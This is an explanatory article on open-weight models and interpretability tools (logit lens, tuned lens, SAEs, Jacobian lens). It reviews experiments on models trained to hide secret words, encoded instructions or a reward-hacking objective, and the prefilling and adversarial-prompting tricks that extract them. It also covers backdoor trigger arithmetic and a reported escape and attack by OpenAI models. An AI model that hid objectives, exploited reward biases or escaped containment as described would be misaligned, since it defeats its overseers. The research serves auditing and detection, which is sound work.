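# Do open weights make a language model's contents knowable? What logit lenses, steering vectors and activation analysis can reveal

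## What an open-weight release contains and what it would take to know it

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they determine how the model turns text into a prediction of what comes next. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) says that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, and lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. Much of the research on what such models contain uses smaller releases, mainly from Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on their owners' servers, and customers send text and get text back.

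Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has every number that goes into its answers, but may still be unable to tell how it will respond to an untried prompt or whether its developer trained it to behave differently for a particular customer. AI companies publicly disagree about how much having the weights helps.

### What the files hold

Most of a release consists of very large tables of numbers (matrices) that hold the parameters. The release also includes a description of the architecture, which fixes the sizes of the matrices and the order in which a computer applies them. A third component, the tokenizer, is a program that cuts text into tokens (words, word fragments and punctuation marks) and gives each token a number. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, works with vectors of 8,192 numbers and has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The model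 has about 70 billion parameters, which take up roughly 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Kimi K3, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is 40 times as large.

Developers usually withhold the training data, the training code and any full record of what they were trying to achieve. Meta published more than most, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* only summarises the data as about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Nobody can tell from those percentages whether a particular document was included. This matters for hidden behaviour because if a developer trained a behaviour in on purpose, some set of training examples caused it, and an outsider with the data could at least search for them.

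A downloaded model lets researchers record everything that happens between the prompt and the answer, and the computation is simple enough to follow for a single token. James Landay, who directs Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), overstates the limits of the usual open-weight release, which he calls "open distribution," in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). His standard for a properly open model is the top tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which requires the code, the tooling, and either the training data or an auditable account of it. Without these, in his view, researchers can only watch a finished system from the outside and guess why it behaves as it does.

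### One token's path through the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers of the same general design. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour, sets out the arithmetic. One example is the text "The capital of France is" processed by a model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B.

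The tokenizer turns the text into a short list of token IDs. Each ID selects one row of the embedding matrix, which has 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers, a little over a billion in all. The row for "is" becomes the starting value of the residual stream at that position. The residual stream is a vector, one per token position, that every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which brings in information from other positions. For the token "is", attention computes a relevance score for that token and each one before it, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds a mixture of the corresponding vectors, each first multiplied by further matrices. In this way the vector at "is" comes to carry information about "capital" and "France". The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, which works on one position at a time.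 Roughly, one matrix compares the vector with 28,672 patterns, and another adds a particular vector for each pattern that matched. If x is the vector that enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling steps:

a = x + attention(x and the vectors before it)

next x = a + feed-forward(a)

After 80 layers the vector at "is" is therefore the original embedding plus 160 additions. A last matrix, the unembedding matrix, turns it into 128,000 scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the program raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

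probability of token i = exp(score i) / sum of exp(score j) over all tokens j

A token that scores 2 points above another is about 7.4 times as probable. The program picks a token, most likely "Paris", appends it to the text and starts again.

Because the layers only add to one vector, a researcher can apply the unembedding matrix before the final layer, at layer 40 for instance, and see which tokens score highest at that point. This technique is called the logit lens.

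### Directions, probes and features

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes at one layer and one token position while processing a text. In the residual stream at the end of each layer alone, Llama 3 70B produces 80 × 8,192 = 655,360 such numbers per token, or about 655 million for a text of a thousand tokens. Anyone running the model can record all of these numbers, but they come without labels for what they represent.

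The individual numbers also don't correspond to individual ideas. Researchers found early on that a single neuron (one unit of a feed-forward network) often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations. A space of 8,192 dimensions can hold only 8,192 directions at exact right angles to each other, but it can hold vastly more at nearly right angles. Under this explanation, a concept's strength in an activation is how far the activation extends along the concept's direction. Researchers can also add a vector in that direction, called a steering vector, to the activations to push the model's behaviour towards the concept.

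A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read one property from activations. To build one for truthfulness, the researcher runs a set of true and false statements through the model, records an activation for each, and fits a formula that separates the two groups. Zhang and colleagues warn that a probe's accuracy shows only that the information is present in a readable form, not that the model uses it. A probe also needs labelled examples, so someone has to think of the property first.

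Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can be trained without labelled examples. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then to rebuild the activation from that list. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the entries, and the second penalty pushes most entries to zero. The list is typically 16 to 128 times as long as the activation, so for Llama 3 70B it would have about 131,000 to 1 million entries. Each entry is a feature with its own direction, and people or another AI model name it by looking at the texts that make it nonzero.

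It is unclear how complete such a dictionary can be. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that the company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he guesses that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If he is right, the 30 million are at most about 3% of the total. The SAE also never rebuilds the original activation exactly, and no feature in the dictionary describes the part it loses.

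Most experiments on hidden behaviour depend on fine-tuning, or training a finished model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples, to give it a skill, a style or a rule. The resulting file has the same structure but somewhat different numbers. Researchers use fine-tuning to make "model organisms", models deliberately given a known flaw or secret, so that they can check detection methods against the right answer. Amodei describes an exercise at Anthropic in which a "red team" gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and several "blue teams" had to work out what was wrong with it. Multiple blue teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools, which are methods for explaining a model from its internals. However, the teams knew there was a flaw to find, unlike someone who downloads a model from the internet.

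### Three grades of knowing

Knowing what a model contains can mean three quite different things, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest sense of knowing a model's contents is being able to compute any of its internal numbers, and open weights make this fully possible. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can calculate every activation at every layer for any text, and can repeat the calculation and get the same result up to rounding. A customer of a closed model cannot do this unless the company allows it. But being able to compute a number does not show what the number means, or what the model will produce for some other text.

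Being able to test for a property that someone has already named is a stronger kind of knowledge. For example, a researcher might test whether the model represents a statement as false while asserting it, or whether it recognises a certain politician's name. The researcher can gather examples, train a probe or search a list of features, and then measure how often the method is right. The measurement should include the false positive rate, which is the share of clean models or texts that the method wrongly flags. A positive result can be convincing, but a negative result is weaker evidence because the property may be present in a form that the probe cannot detect, or may appear only on texts that the researcher did not try.

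The strongest kind of knowledge about a model would let someone rule out hidden behaviours on every possible input, including any kind that would matter but that nobody has thought of. The claim that a model has no such behaviours is either true or false, because the weights and the input together determine the probability of every output. But even if a computer of unlimited speed ran every prompt up to a given length, someone would still have to recognise the bad outputs, and code with a subtle security flaw looks much like code without one.

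A method can be very good at testing for properties an investigator names and still do almost nothing to rule out others. It is harder to establish whether any method can find a behaviour the investigator did not have in mind, and researchers mainly use model organisms to measure this.

### Why prompts are not enough

The obvious way to find out what a model does is to prompt it. This is a black-box method, meaning that it uses only inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use the weights and activations. A short calculation shows the limits of testing with prompts.

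Suppose a developer has trained a model to behave normally except when the prompt contains a secret sequence of three tokens. The hidden behaviour is a backdoor and the sequence is its trigger. With a vocabulary of 128,000, the number of possible triggers is

128,000 × 128,000 × 128,000 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁵

or about two thousand million million. At a million prompts a second, a tester would need 66 years to try them all. A fourth token raises that to about 8.5 million years. The vocabulary matters too. A table in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) gives 32,000 tokens for the older Llama 2 and 200,019 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Three-token triggers would take about a year to exhaust for Llama 2 and some 250 years for GPT-4o at the same speed.

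The calculation understates the tester's difficulty by assuming that the tester knows the trigger's length and position in the prompt, and can recognise the backdoor on sight. It also overstates the difficulty by treating all sequences as equally likely. A real attacker may well choose a date, a company's name or an ordinary phrase, and a tester who guesses the theme could find it in an afternoon. Still, the number of prompts tested gives no assurance by itself, because a billion clean results would cover less than one in two million of the possible triggers.

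Asking the model does not solve this problem. Amodei compares it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which may tell you something but is unreliable when the aim is to detect deception.

White-box methods have an advantage, because the parameters that produce the backdoor are in the file whatever the prompt. The same 140 gigabytes of matrices process prompts with and without the trigger, so an investigator who could read them directly would never need to guess its three tokens. Nobody can yet read them this way, and most methods work on activations instead, which do depend on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues point out that, for methods that look for unusually strong activations, the components responsible for a behaviour stay dormant if the chosen texts fail to bring it out. Activations from a million ordinary texts may therefore contain no trace of the backdoor, unless training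 it in also changed how the model processes ordinary text.

The weights allow a more effective search than blind guessing. A tester can use them to calculate how a small change to each part of the prompt would raise or lower a chosen quantity, such as the score of a particular output token, and then follow the changes that raise it. Because the tester has to choose the quantity, this is another way of testing for something already named. The calculation also holds only for small changes, and Zhang and colleagues advise checking its results by intervening directly on the model.

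### The public dispute over inspection

In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3 set off an argument in the United States about whether to restrict open-weight models, and claims about inspection became part of it. The main document on the open side is an industry letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Nvidia's copy (2026) lists the first 25 signatories, among them Meta, Mistral, IBM and Hugging Face, which runs the largest site for sharing models. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell closed models, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability.

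The signatories define open-weight models as ones that anyone can "download, inspect, modify, and run on their own infrastructure". They suggest that openness may be one of the most important paths to AI safety, comparing it to open-source software, where many people can read the code and find faults. The inspection they describe, however, consists of testing what a model does. They write of researchers who "examine their behavior, identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards", and they mention benchmarks and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The letter contains no claim that anyone can read a model's intentions or rule out a backdoor from its weights. The signatories also acknowledge that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since a developer cannot control a model after release and modified copies are hard to trace.

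Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had gone somewhat further three days earlier. Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) reports an interview in which he suggested that openness makes AI more secure because outside researchers can inspect the models, expose weaknesses and build defences. He also called it a misconception that a downloaded Chinese model gives Beijing a "backdoor", because companies can customise the model and run it inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. This is a good answer to the fear that the model will send data back to China, but it does not address a backdoor in the sense of a trained response to a trigger, since a model in a sandbox can still write faulty code for the company that runs it.

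Nvidia then founded an alliance for open models and argued that defenders are at a disadvantage when they "cannot inspect, adapt and run" advanced AI themselves. The supporting example, reported in Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), was an attack on Hugging Face that month by OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs with commercial closed models, but they refused, so it used open models on its own machines. This is evidence that being able to run a model without the owner's permission is useful, but it has little bearing on whether anyone can tell what the model contains.

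The best-known statement on the other side is a year older. On the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025, Alex Kantrowitz asked Amodei whether free models might one day replace Anthropic's. Amodei replied that open source does not work in AI as it has elsewhere, because people can read the source code of ordinary software, whereas "Here we can't see inside the model" (transcript by The Singju Post). For business purposes, he said, he cared only whether a rival's model was good, not whether it was open. He then added that Anthropic was increasingly offering cloud customers the things that people do with weights, such as fine-tuning, and was looking at ways to let them investigate activations, so he must have accepted that a model's internals can be reached. His complaint, which he makes at length in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, is that these internals are "vast matrices of billions of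 numbers" whose workings nobody designed and nobody can yet explain. By his account, this is equally true of Anthropic's own models.

The two positions conflict less than the slogans do. Huang and Nvidia are right that a download permits examinations that a closed model does not, and Amodei is right that the comparison with source code fails, because no programmer wrote the weights. They disagree about whether openness makes models safer in practice. Anthropic did not sign the letter. In a reply Anthropic published a few days later, Amodei denied ever having sought a ban, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and rejected the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He proposed mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with alignment among the risks to test for. He did not repeat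 the remark about seeing inside, and took no position on whether outsiders can inspect weights. Testing before release is a sensible demand, but if it consists of prompts, the trigger calculation applies to it too.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia gains from every additional model that needs its chips, while Anthropic makes its money by selling access to models that only it can run. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Neither the letter nor Amodei's reply cites a case in which outsiders found a hidden behaviour in a released model by looking at its internals, or tried and failed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) had already observed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that open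 weights allow more open research and testing, but that there was still little research on safety tools made specifically for open-weight models.

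## The Taboo models: reading a secret word with the logit lens

The logit lens is the simplest way to look inside a downloaded model, because it needs no training and only one matrix, which comes with the weights. In 2025 a group of researchers tried it on open models they had trained not to reveal a secret, and compared it with methods that don't use activations. The lens recovered many of the secrets, but in most of the comparisons one of the other methods recovered more.

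### How the logit lens works

If h is the residual-stream vector at layer l, the model's real output is

softmax(W_U norm(h + everything added after layer l))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, norm rescales the last vector, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens drops the later additions:

logit lens at layer l = softmax(W_U norm(h))

A toy example shows the arithmetic. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, "gold", "metal" and "this", and activations have two numbers instead of several thousand. The activation at some middle layer is (2, 1), and the rows of W_U for the three tokens are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, -1). Leaving out the normalisation, the scores are

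gold: 2×1 + 1×1 = 3

metal: 2×1 + 1×0 = 2

this: 2×0 + 1×(-1) = -1

Raising e to these powers gives about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.4, which add up to 27.8, so the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%. If the later layers then add (-1, -3), the final vector is (1, -2), the scores become -1, 1 and 2, and the model writes "this" with a probability of 71%. Someone who applies the lens halfway through sees "gold", even though the output is "this". Researchers who use the lens on secret-keeping models hope to find this pattern.

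In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described the logit lens and found that a middle layer often makes sense when a computer treats it as the last one, though nothing in the arithmetic guarantees this. The model was the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The top tokens in the earliest layers were nonsense, or words of roughly the right grammatical kind. A "pretty good guess" appeared somewhere in the middle, and the remaining layers refined it. For a passage that began "model with 175", the early guess was "million" (the true next word was "billion").

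nostalgebraist gave two reasons why this works at all. Each layer computes x + f(x), so a layer that learns nothing passes its input on unchanged, and neighbouring layers tend to go on using the same directions for the same things. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over one big one. But a model could do exactly the same computation while rotating its vectors at every layer, and then the lens would return rubbish although no information had gone missing. In the toy example, a quarter turn clockwise takes (2, 1) to (1, -2), and the lens reports "this" instead of "gold". That is the same reading as before, when later layers really had overwritten the word.

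In one of the GPT-2 examples, the text used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and the model correctly predicted the second "plasma". To do so, it must have carried some record of the word through the network, but the lens did not rank "plasma" highly until the last few layers. nostalgebraist warned that the method shows only some of what is going on. *PatchLens* (2026) also warns that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never reach the top of the list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that the lens, like a probe, gives only correlational evidence.

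### Where it fails, and a learned correction

The logit lens worked well on GPT-2 but revealed little about GPT-Neo, a later open family of similar design. nostalgebraist tried keeping the model's final layer in the calculation, which helped only partly. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) applied this patched version to GPT-Neo-2.7B and got no interpretable predictions before layer 21. With the multilingual model BLOOM and Meta's small OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the last word the model had read.

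They also found that, averaged over a lot of text, the lens gives some tokens far more probability than the model's real output does. The gap was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, a small and a large Pythia model differ by 0.0068 bits. When someone uses the lens to look for a secret word, a word near the top of the list may be there only because the lens always gives it too much probability.

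Belrose and colleagues trace much of the trouble to what they call representational drift. The directions along which activations vary change gradually from layer to layer, and often change sharply at the end, so the unembedding matrix fits the last layer and misreads earlier ones. Their repair, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

tuned lens at layer l = logit lens applied to (A h + b)

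The matrix A can rotate and stretch the activation, and the vector b shifts it. To fit them, the researchers run ordinary text through the frozen model and adjust A and b until the probabilities from layer l match the model's final ones as closely as possible. In the toy example, A would reverse the quarter turn. The gain over the raw lens is largest in the middle of a network. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the raw lens decoded middle layers with an accuracy of about 0.05 to 0.08, and a learned linear lens raised this to between 0.30 and 0.36.

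A tuned lens also still works after a model is fine-tuned. Belrose and colleagues trained one on Meta's LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, where it did nearly as well as a lens trained on Vicuna itself. An investigator could therefore train the lens on a trusted base model and use it on a suspect model made from that base. Its drawback for finding secrets is that it learns to predict what the model is about to write, and a secret-keeping model never writes its secret. The Jacobian lens, a later correction, uses an activation's average effect on future outputs as well as the present one. The experiments on secret-keeping models used the raw lens.

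### Twenty models that each hide a word

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without saying it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (May 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues based a set of model organisms on this game. They picked 20 common English nouns that are each a single token, such as "moon", "smile" and "ship", and fine-tuned a separate copy of Google's Gemma 2 9B for each.

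Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the training conversations. Each runs for three to five turns, in which a simulated user asks for hints or guesses wrongly and the assistant gives clues. The researchers checked that neither the secret word nor its variants appeared in the conversations, and the user never guessed correctly, so the model being trained had to infer the word from the clues. After training, the "moon" model described itself as "a solitary traveler in the night sky" but would not reveal its word. The models also do not confirm a correct guess.

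The readout rests on a simple argument. A model that gives good hints about a smile must represent the idea of a smile somewhere, even if later layers keep the word out of the answer. Cywiński and colleagues plotted the logit-lens probability of "smile" at every layer while the model was giving hints, and saw a peak at around layers 30 to 37 of the model's 42. It tended to fall on unremarkable tokens, such as a comma, "a" or "the". From such plots they settled on layer 32 and built an automatic procedure:

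1. Ask the model for a hint and record its activations at layer 32 for every token of its reply.
2. Apply the logit lens at each position, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Average each token's probability over all the positions.
4. Strike out every token that the model actually wrote, since it never writes the secret.
5. Return the token with the highest average, or the top five.

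Averaging matters because the secret word appears only at some positions, and nobody knows beforehand which. Removing words that appear in the reply keeps its ordinary vocabulary from crowding the list.

They compared this with an SAE, also at layer 32, and with several black-box methods. In naive prompting, they just asked for the word. In adversarial prompting, they used tricks such as fake debugging commands. In prefilling, they wrote the first words of the model's answer, for instance "My secret word is", and let the model continue, either at the start of a conversation or after three rounds of hints. In the last method, a separate model guessed the word from the hints. They made ten attempts at each model with every method except adversarial prompting, for which they made ten in each of four styles and averaged the results over the styles.

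| Method | Found the word at least once in ten attempts | Most frequent guess was right | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive prompting | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial prompting | 17.5% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prefilling, no play beforehand | 15% | 0% | 2% |
| Prefilling after three rounds of hints | 70% | 60% | 57.5% |
| Another model guesses from the hints | 95% | 80% | 54.5% |
| Logit lens, top token | 35% | 25% | 16.5% |
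| Logit lens, top five tokens | 75% | 20% | 35% |
| SAE, top feature | 35% | 10% | 12% |
| SAE, top five features | 55% | 10% | 35% |

Cywiński and colleagues treat the 75% for the logit lens as the main figure because a person can check a short list. The result is real, since nobody had told the program the word, the model never wrote it, and Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. But taking five tokens from each of ten replies gives up to 50 candidates, while prefilling produced at most ten answers and did almost as well. With one guess per reply, the lens found the word for 35% of the models, half the rate of prefilling after some of the game had been played. Checking the list also takes work, because the model will not confirm the right word. The investigator would have to compare each candidate with the hints, and the separate model found the word from the hints without any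 list.

That separate model's success is not surprising, because the hints are supposed to give the word away. Cywiński and colleagues discount it for this reason and argue that it would not carry over to a model that was actively concealing an objective. That seems right, but the hints also help the lens, which works here because the model has to call up the word to give each one.

To score the SAE automatically, the researchers first looked up by hand which of its 16,000 features corresponded to each of the 20 secret words, then checked whether that feature was among the most active. An investigator who did not know the word would have had to interpret the features without this help.

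### Three kinds of secret

In October 2025, largely the same team published a harder and more careful test, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues). They trained three families of models. The first again hides a word ("gold", "moon" or "cloud"), this time with extra training examples in which users demand the word and the model declines. The second, made from Llama 3.3 70B, receives an instruction such as "deliver your message as a telegram" in Base64, a standard way of writing text as a string of letters and digits. The model follows the instruction but refuses to decode it for the user. The third, made from Gemma 2 9B, answers as if it knew that the user is a woman (or, in another copy, a man), but denies knowing this. Asked how much iron the user needs, the "female" version gives the recommended amount for women.

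The researchers also mixed in ten turns of unrelated chat for every turn that taught the secret. A model trained only on one game may carry traces of the game in its activations on every text, and a method that picks up these traces could look better than it would on a realistic model. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), which reused these models, cites the general chat data as a protection against this problem.

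A small language model, rather than a person, played the auditor. It read one exchange with the secret-keeping model, along with what one tool had extracted, and then guessed the secret. The tools included the logit lens and four other white-box methods. One compares an activation directly with each token's embedding, skipping the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. Two use an SAE and give the auditor either descriptions of the active features or the tokens closest to them. The fourth adds random noise to the activations to try to disrupt the concealment. The black-box methods were sampling at a high temperature (which makes the model's choice of words more random), showing the model many dialogues in which an assistant reveals secrets, and two kinds of prefilling. One kind starts the assistant's answer, and the other has the model write the user's side of the conversation, starting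 from words such as "Yes, it's:", because training may have taught the model to keep the secret only when it writes as the assistant.

In each cell of the table below, the first figure is for ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint or for advice on posture, and the second is for direct demands to reveal the secret. A dash means the researchers did not run the test. For the word and the user's gender, the figures are the percentage of correct guesses. For the encoded instruction, the auditor made five guesses, and GPT-4 graded how close the best one came to the true instruction, shown here on a scale up to 100.

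| What the auditor received | Secret word | Encoded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 42 / 1 | 24 / 13 | 52 / 50 |
| Logit lens tokens | 84 / 4 | 19 / 21 | 68 / 66 |
| Tokens most similar to the activation | 85 / 3 | 49 / 52 | 56 / 58 |
| SAE, nearest tokens | 85 / 3 | 35 / 42 | 58 / 61 |
| SAE, feature descriptions | 62 / 1 | 20 / 26 | 85 / 87 |
| Noise in the activations | – / 1 | – / 17 | – / 57 |
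| High temperature | – / 2 | – / 23 | – / 60 |
| Many dialogues that betray secrets | – / 2 | – / 18 | – / 56 |
| Prefilled answer | – / 4 | – / 96 | – / 95 |
| Prefilled answer with noise | – / 5 | – / 92 | – / 95 |
| Prefilled user's turn | – / 7 | – / 97 | – / 98 |

Prefilling almost always reveals two of the three secrets, and no white-box method does nearly as well on one of them, the encoded instruction. Cywiński and colleagues conclude that white-box methods work best for the remaining secret, the word. On requests for hints, these methods doubled the auditor's success rate from 42% to about 85%, but nobody tried prefilling on those requests. On direct demands, every method almost always failed. Prefilling the user's turn succeeded 7% of the time, slightly more often than the lens at 4%.

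Prefilling fails on the secret word. The "gold" model rarely refused to complete the sentence, but it often named a wrong word, such as "secret". When the researchers asked for the word in another language and prefilled the answer, the success rate rose sharply. They suspect that training had made the English token "gold" less likely without affecting its translations. If so, someone could have got past the concealment by trying a few languages.

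In these experiments, the most useful thing about having the weights was the freedom to write any prompt. Prefilling uses no activations, but it requires control over the whole text that the model continues, including the assistant's and user's turns. Anyone who runs a downloaded model has this control. The provider of a closed model may not offer it, and Cywiński and colleagues class continuing a half-written user turn as outside standard access.

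### Why a refusal hides the word from the lens

The logit lens's fall from 84% to 4% is the most informative result about inspection in general. The model, the layer and the secret are the same in both tests, and only the user's request differs. When the user asks for a clue, the model has to work with the idea of gold. In the readout for one such reply, "gold" comes first and the top hundred tokens include Spanish, Turkish, Chinese and Russian words for gold or golden. If the user demands the secret instead, the model can produce a stock apology without using the word, and in most cases the activations contain little sign of it. Cywiński and colleagues print one refusal in which "gold" again tops the list, but they call it cherry-picked.

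In a later replication, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found the same dependence on the prompt. They made 20 Taboo models from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using five secret words. Some of the models give hints, and others refuse attempts to extract the secret. The raw logit lens was of little use at the layer they examined, because features common to all assistant replies dominated its output. They therefore subtracted the original Qwen3-8B's average activation from the fine-tuned model's and applied the lens to the difference. The secret word then ranked high while a model was giving hints. When a model refused or answered an unrelated question, the word was harder to find, and in some settings its rank was about what chance would produce.

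Linear probes on the same activations identified the secret almost perfectly, even for unrelated questions. Bersia and Gaintseva caution against treating this result as a solution. The same fine-tuned models supplied both the training and the test examples, so a probe could have learned to recognise the individual model rather than the concept it was hiding.

Karvonen and colleagues got better results with what they call activation oracles, language models trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. On direct demands for the secret word, their best oracle was still right only 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of the earlier white-box methods. On the encoded instruction, the scores were 59% and 52%.

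Bersia and Gaintseva also found that training an oracle on the activations of a particular secret-keeping model made it worse at naming that model's secret, though they had expected it to become a specialist in that secret. On hint-giving models trained only on the game, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the secret 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. Probes could still find the word inside these last oracles, so the information had reached them, but they had learned not to report it. An investigator who adapts a tool to a suspect model may therefore make it worse at finding what that model hides.

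### What the investigators knew beforehand

The experiments show that a model's activations can reveal a word the model never writes. They are much weaker evidence that someone could use the lens to find an unknown secret in a model downloaded from the internet, because the researchers had three kinds of help that such a person would lack.

All the words in the game were single tokens. The logit lens can only return tokens, so it is suited to single-token secrets, as Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge. An objective such as "recommend this company's products when the user seems undecided" has no row in the unembedding matrix, and at best the lens might show fragments of it. When the secret was a longer, encoded instruction, the auditor did slightly worse on ordinary requests with the lens's tokens than with the exchange alone (19 against 24). The comparison with token embeddings was more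 successful, but it needed a pipeline of several stages to filter the tokens at each position and piece the instruction together word by word. When the secret was the user's gender, the lens often returned words for both sexes, and the auditor had to go by which ranked higher.

The researchers also used secrets they already knew to choose which layer to read. In May they picked layer 32 because they had seen known secrets appear there. In October they used separate prompts for tuning and testing, but they still tuned on models whose secrets they knew. They also chose where in the text to look. They read the markers that open the assistant's turn to find the secret word, the Base64 string to find the encoded instruction, and the words "I" and "my" in the user's question to find the gender. Each choice makes sense once one knows what the model is hiding. An investigator without that knowledge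 would have to search the top five tokens at every layer and position. For a 50-token reply from Gemma 2 9B, that is 42 × 50 × 5 = 10,500 entries, most of them irrelevant. The investigator could start with the layer that worked on the Taboo models, but another kind of secret might not appear there.

Finally, the auditor knew what kind of thing it was looking for. Its instructions in the word game said that the model had a secret word and gave hints about it, and that tokens from the middle layer "often represent the exact secret word itself". In the gender test it only had to choose between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time. These tests therefore don't measure whether the lens would lead anyone to suspect a secret in the first place.

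They also don't give a false positive rate, because the auditor always had to name a word and could not answer that the model had no secret. One control experiment suggests that this matters. It used hints from the secret-keeping model but logit-lens tokens from the original Gemma 2 9B, which has no secret. The auditor's success rate fell to 19%, less than half of what it achieved from the hints alone, because the irrelevant tokens drew it away from words it would otherwise have guessed. Prefilling has the same weakness, since almost any model will finish the sentence "My secret word is" whether or not it has one.

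## A hidden training objective: the Jacobian lens against the logit lens

Each Taboo model hid one word, and the auditor knew to look for a word. A hidden aim that shapes many different answers is harder to find, because no single token stands for it. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with such an aim and challenged teams of researchers to find it. In July 2026, another group at Anthropic examined the same model with a new tool, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), and found signs of the aim that the logit lens did not show.

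### The auditing game

Developers commonly train a language model using a second network, called a reward model, that scores its answers. The language model learns to give answers that score well, so it may learn to exploit any bias in the reward model. Marks and colleagues built an extreme case by teaching a model that reward models share a fixed set of biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate or for answers that recommend bottled water. They also trained it to cater to these biases and to hide this from users.

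Anthropic describes the test that followed as a blind auditing game. A red team trained the model behind an information barrier, then gave four blue teams the model and a representative sample of its training data. The blue teams began with an open-ended investigation. Later they received one of the 52 bias-pleasing behaviours the model had learned, and had to explain its root cause.

Several teams succeeded. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) write in *The Model Organism Lottery* that sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and that teams identified the objective by inspecting which features were active. This method requires access to the model's activations.

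The game is still weak evidence about open weights, because the teams also had training data, which someone who downloads a model almost never gets. If the sample contains documents about biased reward models, a text search will find them, and a team that has read them will also know which SAE features to examine. A fair test of the weights alone would need teams that had the weights but no data and no example of the behaviour.

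### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the J-lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Where the logit lens skips the remaining layers, the J-lens first estimates what they usually do to an activation, and corrects for it. To build the lens, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run a text of 128 tokens through the model and record the residual stream at every layer and position.
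2. For layer l and position t, calculate how a tiny change to each number in the activation would change each number in the final-layer vector, both at position t and at every later position t'. These rates of change are derivatives, and the table that holds them is called a Jacobian matrix.
3. Average the tables over all the positions and over about 1,000 texts resembling those used in pretraining. This leaves one matrix, J_l, for each layer.
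4. To read an activation h, multiply it by J_l, then normalise and unembed it as the logit lens does.

In symbols:

J_l = average over texts, t and t' ≥ t of ∂h(final, t') / ∂h(l, t)

J-lens at layer l = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

If J_l is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the second formula becomes the logit lens.

The toy example with the tokens "gold", "metal" and "this" shows what the correction does. There, a model that had stored "gold" with a quarter turn held the activation (1, -2), and the logit lens returned "this". Suppose the later layers turn the vector back. Raising its first number by 0.01 then raises the second number of the final vector by 0.01, and raising its second number by 0.01 lowers the first number of the final vector by 0.01. From these two results,

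J = [0, -1; 1, 0]

J × (1, -2) = (2, 1)

The scores for (2, 1) are 3, 2 and -1, and the lens returns "gold".

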